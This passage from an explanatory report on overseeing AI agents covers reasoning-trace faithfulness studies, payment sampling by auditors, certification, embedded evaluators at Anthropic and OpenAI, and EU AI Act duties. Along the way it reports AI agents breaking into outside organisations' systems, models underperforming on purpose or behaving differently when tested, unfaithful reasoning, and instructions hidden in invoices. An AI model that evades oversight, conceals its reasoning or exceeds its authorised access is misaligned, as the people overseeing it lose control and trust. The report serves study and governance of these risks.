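The records also include employees' names and response times. This data helps a company notice reviewers who have stopped checking, but it is also a minute-by-minute record of their work, so the company should limit who can see it.

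### Whether written reasoning is evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. This text may help explain why an agent made a payment, but IMDA cautions that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring the reasoning, and Casper and Mindermann want developers to log it, including plans the agent rejected. The reviewer who audits Dayos's IT tickets also reads it.

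Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Earlier research that Young cites found 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these models is newer than early 2026, and the results vary so much that a company should not assume one model's figure holds for another. The measurement is also uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

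Young's keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. A log that keeps only the agent's final answer would lose most of these acknowledgments.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to an agent's work than multiple-choice questions are. A small OpenAI model had to move through a grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. At the median, its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the text stated a choice explicitly, and in nearly all of them the preference had settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) before the statement. The second half of the reasoning may therefore often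 justify a choice that the model has already made.

But the reasoning did affect the model's choices. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice followed it. They also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and chose that direction anyway. These cases come from a toy grid, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often an invoice agent would do the same.

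*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) places the fault at a different step, finding that agents do carry out the decisions they state but fail to draw correct conclusions from their own reasoning. If that holds for the invoice agent, its stated decision is better evidence than the reasoning before it. That reasoning may even be made up. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which the model invented plausible reasoning to support a given answer. Anthropic could see this in the model's internal workings, but it did not show in the text.

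Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that unfaithful reasoning, which does not mirror the model's computation, may still be highly informative for monitoring. A passage about avoiding the approval limit deserves attention whether or not it caused the payment. The absence of a suspicious passage is much weaker evidence, so if an attacker hid instructions in an invoice, the manufacturer cannot clear that invoice merely because the agent's reasoning never mentions them.

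The reasoning is therefore most useful as a list of statements to check against other records. If the agent wrote that 400 valves had arrived, the investigator can compare this with the version of the delivery record that the agent retrieved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend software that flags discrepancies between agents' stated intentions and their actions. The manufacturer could apply the same check to facts, and hold any payment where the quantity in the agent's reasoning differs from the delivery record.

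## Having the controls checked by auditors and outside assessors

The manufacturer could explain its overpayment for the valves because a stock count had already revealed a problem. An auditor looks for faults that nobody has reported and tests whether the controls on an agent work. The table compares four ways of doing this, from a few hours spent on a company's own records to several months working inside the company that trains the model.

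| Check | What it can show | Standard applied | Access needed | Who usually pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review of sampled actions | How often an agent's actions were faulty in one period | The company's own rules and error limits | Logs, bank statements, original documents | The company | The company, if it chooses |
| Certification of a management system | Whether the company runs the processes a standard requires | ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, interviews, sampled records | The company | The company can advertise the certificate; the audit report normally stays private |
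| Technical testing | How a model or agent behaved in tests | The tester's methods or the developer's risk framework | The model or agent, sometimes with safeguards removed | Often the developer | The tester, often only with the developer's approval |
| Assessors inside a developer | How the developer trains, monitors and uses its models | Questions agreed for each assessment | Internal models, records, tools and staff | Varies; some assessors refuse payment | The assessor, subject to redactions |

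### Sampling an agent's payments

The manufacturer's internal auditor can review a sample of the 7,000 routine payments that the agent makes each month. For each one, the auditor compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and checks that the agent had permission to pay. A payment of the right amount is still faulty if it should have gone to a human reviewer first. The auditor should draw the sample from the bank statement, since the agent's log may be missing payments. The auditor should also draw it at random after the month ends, so that nobody can predict which payments will be checked.

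If 1% of the payments are faulty, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty payment. This comes from the same formula that gave the number of clean cases an agent needs for promotion. Checking 299 payments at three minutes each takes about 15 hours. If faults are rarer, a sample of this size is much less likely to include one.

| Faulty payments among 7,000 | What the auditor checks | Chance of including at least one |
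|---|---|---|
| 70, in any pattern | 299 at random | 95% |
| 7, in any pattern | 299 at random | 26% |
| 1 | 299 at random | 4% |
| 70, all on one of 20 working days | All 350 from one day chosen at random | 5% |
| 10, all among 100 payments to new suppliers | 299 at random | 35% |
| 10, all among 100 payments to new suppliers | All 100 payments to new suppliers | 100% |

A random sample from the whole month is as likely to catch 70 faulty payments made on one bad Tuesday as 70 scattered over four weeks. An auditor who instead checks a convenient block, such as one day's payments, will probably miss faults clustered on a single day, because 19 of the 20 days contain none. A random sample may also include few payments from a small group where the faults are concentrated. If all ten faulty payments went to new suppliers, checking every payment to new suppliers would find them with a third of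 the work. This depends on guessing correctly where the faults are, so a careful auditor would probably take a random sample as well.

An auditor who finds a fault also can't tell from it how many there are. If one of the 299 payments is faulty, the month's total could be anything from one to about 130, at 95% confidence. The auditor would need a larger sample to tell an isolated mistake from a serious problem.

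Internal reviewers can apply a clear standard, because the quantity on an invoice either matches the delivery or does not. But the manufacturer chooses the auditor and decides who sees the result, so the review may not satisfy a customer or an insurer.

### What a certificate covers

Many companies that want outside confirmation use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company has for AI. To meet the standard, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, choose controls, and justify leaving out any control on the standard's list. It must also audit itself at planned intervals and correct the problems it finds. One of the listed controls is keeping event logs, at least while a system is in use.

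A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers, such as what auditors must know, to the general international rules for certification bodies. Under those rules, a certifier may not help design the management system it certifies. It audits the company at least once a year and reassesses the whole system every three years. The company pays the certifier, much as companies pay their financial auditors.

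None of this shows that the invoice agent pays the right amounts. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, so a manufacturer whose agent gets 1% of payments wrong can still be certified if it sets its own limit, measures errors against it and acts when the agent exceeds it. The manufacturer also chooses which activities the certificate covers and could leave out the accounts department. Even if the certificate covers the agent, the certifier samples records from the whole management system and may look at only a handful of payments. The agent's model or prompt may then change several times before the next annual audit.

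A certificate is still some evidence that a supplier has made someone responsible for its agents and follows up on failures. A buyer should first read the certificate's scope, then ask for error rates and test results for the particular agent.

Certification schemes written for agents try to close this gap by testing the agent as well as reviewing the paperwork. One is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. An insurer has a reason to be strict because it loses money when a certified agent causes a claim, but it also has a reason to be lenient because certifying more agents brings in more customers.

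### Testing the system itself

Technical testers run a model or an agent and record what it does. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of this work. Outside laboratories apply their own tests to early versions of a model, reviewers examine the methods OpenAI used in its own tests, and subject experts try realistic tasks and rate how much the model helped. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards so they could see what the underlying model could do. It let other testers read the model's reasoning, which can reveal when a model is deliberately underperforming.

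Reviewing a test's methods makes sense when few outsiders have the equipment to repeat it. When OpenAI retrained a downloadable model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, outside reviewers examined the procedure, and OpenAI changed it in response.

OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released, testers needed its written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but a tester who found something alarming before a release could not tell the public without the company's consent.

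A good test result for a model is weak evidence about an agent built on it, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, points out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The software around a model affects performance so much that a weaker model can beat a stronger one, and testing a complete agent remains expensive. The manufacturer would need testers to attack its own agent while it is connected to copies of the company's payment tool and supplier register.

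Even then, the agent may do worse in use than in the test. Tiedrich (2026) explains in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that models can produce inflated results and test environments can differ from the real world. Casper and Mindermann say that models' awareness of being tested is one of the behaviours that now seriously hamper safety testing. They add that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify that oversight.

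### METR's staff at Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. A model can do damage long before that, while it is still inside the developer. The activity that reached Hugging Face's systems, for example, arose much earlier in development than the final version. Much also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a tester who sees only the model cannot assess those. Apollo stood to gain from the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face example supports it.

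Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it has no veto over what METR publishes. However, it can insist on the removal of certain kinds of sensitive material, which it set out in advance, and it decides what counts as such material.

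Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrated what these terms mean in practice. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. This matters because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

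Deep access led METR to a disagreement with Anthropic that outsiders could hardly have reached alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Outside testers have also found gaps in a developer's monitoring of its own agents, according to METR's *Updates*.

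The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a developer is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained much less that a competitor could use. Under the newer terms, METR saw more and had more to withhold.

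### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo has the most detailed publication rules. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or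 Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, can request more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

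| Assessor | Work | Terms on publication | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions | Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Subversion by models; six staff for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions | Employees' statements need confirmation |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Examines models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Publishes findings as work progresses | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
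| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a later test of monitoring | Publishes independently; OpenAI can redact and request delays | First phase covers one training run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Controls its report; OpenAI can request redactions | No published results on internal-only models; OpenAI approves the staff |

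Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She values these conversations because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

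Von Arx seems right that OpenAI has fallen short of the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees with the criticism but welcomes the work because nobody forced OpenAI to allow it. He thinks the Goodfire agreement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it the hardest of the five to call an audit.

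Because "embedded" can mean different things, a common scale would help readers compare reports. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a US non-profit, proposed four assurance levels for audits of AI developers. They range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

### Whether the assessors can do the job

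Critics of embedded assessment doubt the assessors' independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

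METR told Curi that the appointment came after the investigation had ended. METR states on its website that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It also promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Others in the industry reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well placed to evaluate their models. An outsider with no ties might also lack the experience to recognise a misleading test result.

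Gyges also points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. This is harder to answer, because readers can allow for a social tie they know about but not for evidence an assessor never saw. An assessor who hopes to return next year also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, regardless of who pays the salaries. Transluce's plan to publish OpenAI's refusals is a partial remedy. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can see what OpenAI's managers removed. However, the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

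Capacity is a more practical problem. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website. If they include all six people at Anthropic, work at one developer occupies more than a fifth of the technical staff, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. Money is less scarce. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But qualified evaluators are hard to find quickly, and hiring them from AI companies makes the independence problem worse. Curi reports that one Anthropic employee had already moved to METR.

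The objection about missing criteria comes partly from Cotra (2026), a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model that scores well on a safety benchmark may only have learned in training how to score well.

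The manufacturer's auditor can compare an invoice with a delivery record, but METR had to judge whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, and could conclude only that this was plausible. More access would not necessarily have settled the question, because METR and Anthropic were both unsure how to interpret the evidence they already had. Cotra's objection therefore seems the most serious of the three, at least for audits of developers. It also supports publishing more evidence, since other researchers could then help interpret it.

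The replies so far mostly concern how assessors work. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions evaluators need. This should help readers judge how free the assessor was, but it does not define what counts as a safe model. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls on governments to agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators. It proposes combining companies' own tests with independent assessment, and requiring government testing before the most advanced models are released. Microsoft, which develops AI itself, also wants governments to build on practices the industry already uses.

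All five embedded arrangements exist because a developer agreed to them. Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but depends only on "their goodwill". Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. In Europe, external evaluation is already somewhat less dependent on goodwill, because developers that sign the EU Code commit to it in certain cases.

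## What European law makes compulsory

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act also places duties on companies that build or use AI for certain sensitive purposes, which include deciding who gets a loan but not paying invoices. Most of those duties begin in December 2027 or later.

### How a voluntary code gains legal effect

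The Act states the duties of model developers in general terms. Article 55, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU Code sets specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory that reports within five days has a simple way to show that it met the duty. A developer that has not signed could report on the eighth day, but would have to convince the AI Office that the delay was justified.

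Legislators left the details of risk mitigation to a code so that the rules could change with the technology, according to Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act. He was speaking at a discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about how much a signature protects a company. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of the Act, that following the Code creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming the company complies. But the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, state that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals explain a law and do not create duties, but this one is recent and explicit. A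 signatory should probably treat the Code only as accepted evidence of compliance.

Signing still has advantages. Under the Act, the Commission must consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code alone, so a signatory that ignores the Code mainly loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

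The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 organisations that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Act still applies to all these companies. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that do not follow the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means.

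### What the safety and security chapter demands

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and so falls under this chapter, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold but may argue that its model is an exception.

Signatories must assess every such model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. They must also look for other risks that follow from the model's abilities. The chapter regulates models, but it also covers what they do inside agents. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe, developers must test a model with tools and supporting software attached, as part of an agent that takes a sequence of actions. They must also consider the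 risks of a model learning after release or colluding with other AI systems.

Before releasing a model, a signatory decides whether each risk is acceptable, using risk tiers linked to the model's capabilities and a safety margin for errors in its own tests. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. One safeguard is staged release, for example giving access to vetted users first and widening it as monitoring results come in. GovTech rolled out coding assistants in a similar way. Staged release controls who can use a model, but not what an agent may do without approval. It is also optional, so a signatory can release a model to everyone at once if its other safeguards are sufficient.

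A signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model in addition to running its own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is for a signatory that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It may go ahead but must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could matter a good deal because evaluators are so scarce.

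The results go into a model report, which must reach the AI Office by the time of release. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version on time. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months, and it keeps the underlying documents for at least ten years. The public may see only a summary. Companies that also report under the G7's Hiroshima process can reuse some of this material. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) cites a comparison in which 80% of the questions in the G7 process touched on EU requirements. Of those, 58% matched strongly or partly, or a little under half of all the questions.

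The chapter's reporting deadlines resemble those that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are AI built for the sensitive purposes the Act lists or for safety functions in certain products.

| Event | EU Code: model developer reports to the AI Office | Article 73: provider of a high-risk system reports to a national authority |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
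| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |
| Widespread infringement affecting several EU countries | No separate deadline | 2 days |

These are maximum periods for a first report, which may be incomplete. Under the Code, each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

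### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Model developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, though they have until August 2027 to comply for older models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

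In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model. The last may help an agent developer that cannot get adequate documentation for the model it depends on.

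The AI Office soon faced a harder case. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. Both companies later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office was asking about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use.

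On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the AI Office had therefore used its power to request information but had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

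A formal case would test whether the Act applies before a model goes on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development at that stage, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the exemption covers the incidents. But Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both readings are plausible. If the lawyers are right, the Act would impose few obligations during the period in which the most capable models did the most visible damage this year. Signatories to the EU Code commit to assessing risks during development too, but the commitment is voluntary.

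### Logs, oversight and incident reports for high-risk systems

The rest of the Act deals mainly with AI systems, including agents. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer. The demanding duties apply only if the system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its purpose falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

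These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, and their recitals mention no change to the deadlines in Article 73. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act containing Article 73 as a whole, but that article covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it cannot apply until the rules defining those systems do.

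Under Article 12, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must make it possible to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It does not explicitly require logs to record an agent's tool calls, its permissions or the person whose authority it was using, all of which an investigator would want. A provider could argue that logging each final decision is enough, but a regulator could answer that this does not make risks traceable when a system takes twelve steps to reach a decision. The coming standards may settle the question.

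Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for "at least six months", unless other laws say otherwise. The six-month minimum is not always enough, since an applicant who suspects that a bank refused a loan unfairly may take longer than that to find a lawyer. Banks must also keep these logs under the rules for financial records.

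Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Under Article 14, the strength of oversight also depends on "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so an agent that acts more freely needs stronger oversight. This is the closest the Act comes to graduated autonomy, but the Act does not require a company to start with little autonomy or to collect evidence before granting more.

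European law does not generally require a person to approve each important action in advance. It does for remote identification of people, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It allows other high-risk systems more autonomy, so a bank could let an agent decide routine applications alone as long as a competent person could monitor it and intervene. This flexibility is defensible because reviewers missed many errors in the experiments on approval, but it leaves regulators to decide what effective oversight means.

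When a serious incident occurs, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, and the provider must report it to the national authority. The 15-day limit for that report can run from the day the deployer learns of the incident, so a bank that waits a week to inform its provider may leave it only eight days to report.

### Four questions for three companies

Most of a company's duties depend on its role, the model involved, what it uses the system for and when the relevant rules apply. The table gives these details for a developer of an advanced model, a bank whose agent assesses loan applications from individuals, and the manufacturer with the invoice agent. In these examples, the bank and the manufacturer bought their agents from suppliers.

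| | Model developer | Bank | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Role** | Provider of a general-purpose model | Deployer | Deployer |
| **Model** | Above the threshold for systemic risk | Its developer's responsibility | Its developer's responsibility |
| **Use** | Duties apply whatever customers use it for | Creditworthiness of individuals, listed in Annex III | Paying invoices, not listed |
| **Date** | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Staff training duty already applies |
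| **Main duties** | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports, documentation | Competent oversight, logs, monitoring, notice to applicants, rights assessment | Support staff in understanding AI; avoid banned uses |

Before it uses the agent, the bank must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and notify the authority of the result, a duty most private companies do not have. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for this assessment. The credit entry in Annex III covers natural persons, so it would not apply if the bank assessed only loans to companies. An agent that only collects documents for a loan officer might also be exempt if it does not profile the applicant.

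If the bank builds the agent itself, it is the provider as well as the deployer, and has to meet the design duties. The same applies if it gives a general office agent the job of assessing applicants. In that case, the Omnibus requires the original supplier to hand over documentation, explain known failures and provide technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A bank planning such a change should read the supplier's terms first.

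The bank may also benefit from timing, because a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from most of the new duties until its design changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, later units of the same type and model can share this exemption. The exemption could last for years for a conventional scoring program, but an agent's supplier may replace the underlying model every few months, and nobody yet knows whether regulators will treat each replacement as a significant change.

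The manufacturer has few duties by comparison. It must take measures to support its employees' understanding of AI, but it need not guarantee any particular level because the European Union softened this duty in the Omnibus. If the agent writes directly to people at the manufacturer's suppliers, the agent's provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This transparency rule has applied since August 2026 and would bind the manufacturer if it had built the agent in-house. The Act does not require the manufacturer to log payments, have a person approve the large ones or report the €9,600 it overpaid for valves.

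The company could still come under the high-risk rules if one of its controls is an AI tool, bought to check from reviewers' response times and decisions whether they are working carefully. Annex III lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, so the company could have more legal duties for this tool than for the agent under review.

### Whether the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits systems whose limits are clear at release and whose risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that agents meet neither condition. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. It found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An assessment before release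 could easily have missed such uneven performance.

Their criticism of the classification seems the most important for agents. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, and a general agent may have no specific one. A supplier could describe its product as an office assistant and let customers use it to make decisions about people. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would close part of this gap. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a disclaimer would not be enough if the supplier's other materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

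Even with that correction, an agent's purpose is a poor guide to its action-space. A bookkeeping agent that can only read invoices and one that can delete the company's database have the same purpose, so the Act puts them in the same class. IMDA would rate them very differently because it considers write access and reversibility. Defenders of the Act can reply that its high-risk rules exist to protect people's health, safety and rights, not to save companies from their own expensive mistakes. That reply is fair for the bookkeeping agents, but less convincing for an agent that damages other organisations' systems while doing ordinary office work.

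Another difficulty is that Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which assumes that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The objection is weaker for the bank, because defaults eventually show how well the agent chose among the applicants it accepted, although nobody learns how many of those it refused would have repaid.

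The Act also divides responsibility between companies that each know only part of the system. The Omnibus partly addresses this problem. The provider of a high-risk agent must have written agreements with the suppliers of its model, tools and components covering the information and access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, though many agents depend on such tools.

Under the Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same corporate group made both the agent and its model. National authorities supervise most other agents and the companies that use them, so an incident at a bank could involve two regulators as well as a financial services authority. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for supervision.

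The AI Office is small for its task. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counts 38 people in its new enforcement team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk summarises an open letter in which Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask that the EU be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. The AI Office already has the legal power to evaluate a model, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the procedure, which includes appointing independent experts. Outside experts would ease the staff shortage, but the AI Office would be recruiting from the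 same small field as the developers.

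## How guidance becomes a duty elsewhere: statutes, procurement, contracts and liability

Outside the EU, the codes for deployers are still only advice, and the newest statutes mostly bind the few companies that train the largest models. But advice can become an obligation when a law requires companies to explain how they use it, a customer copies it into a contract, or a court treats it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

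### Statutes in California, New York and South Korea

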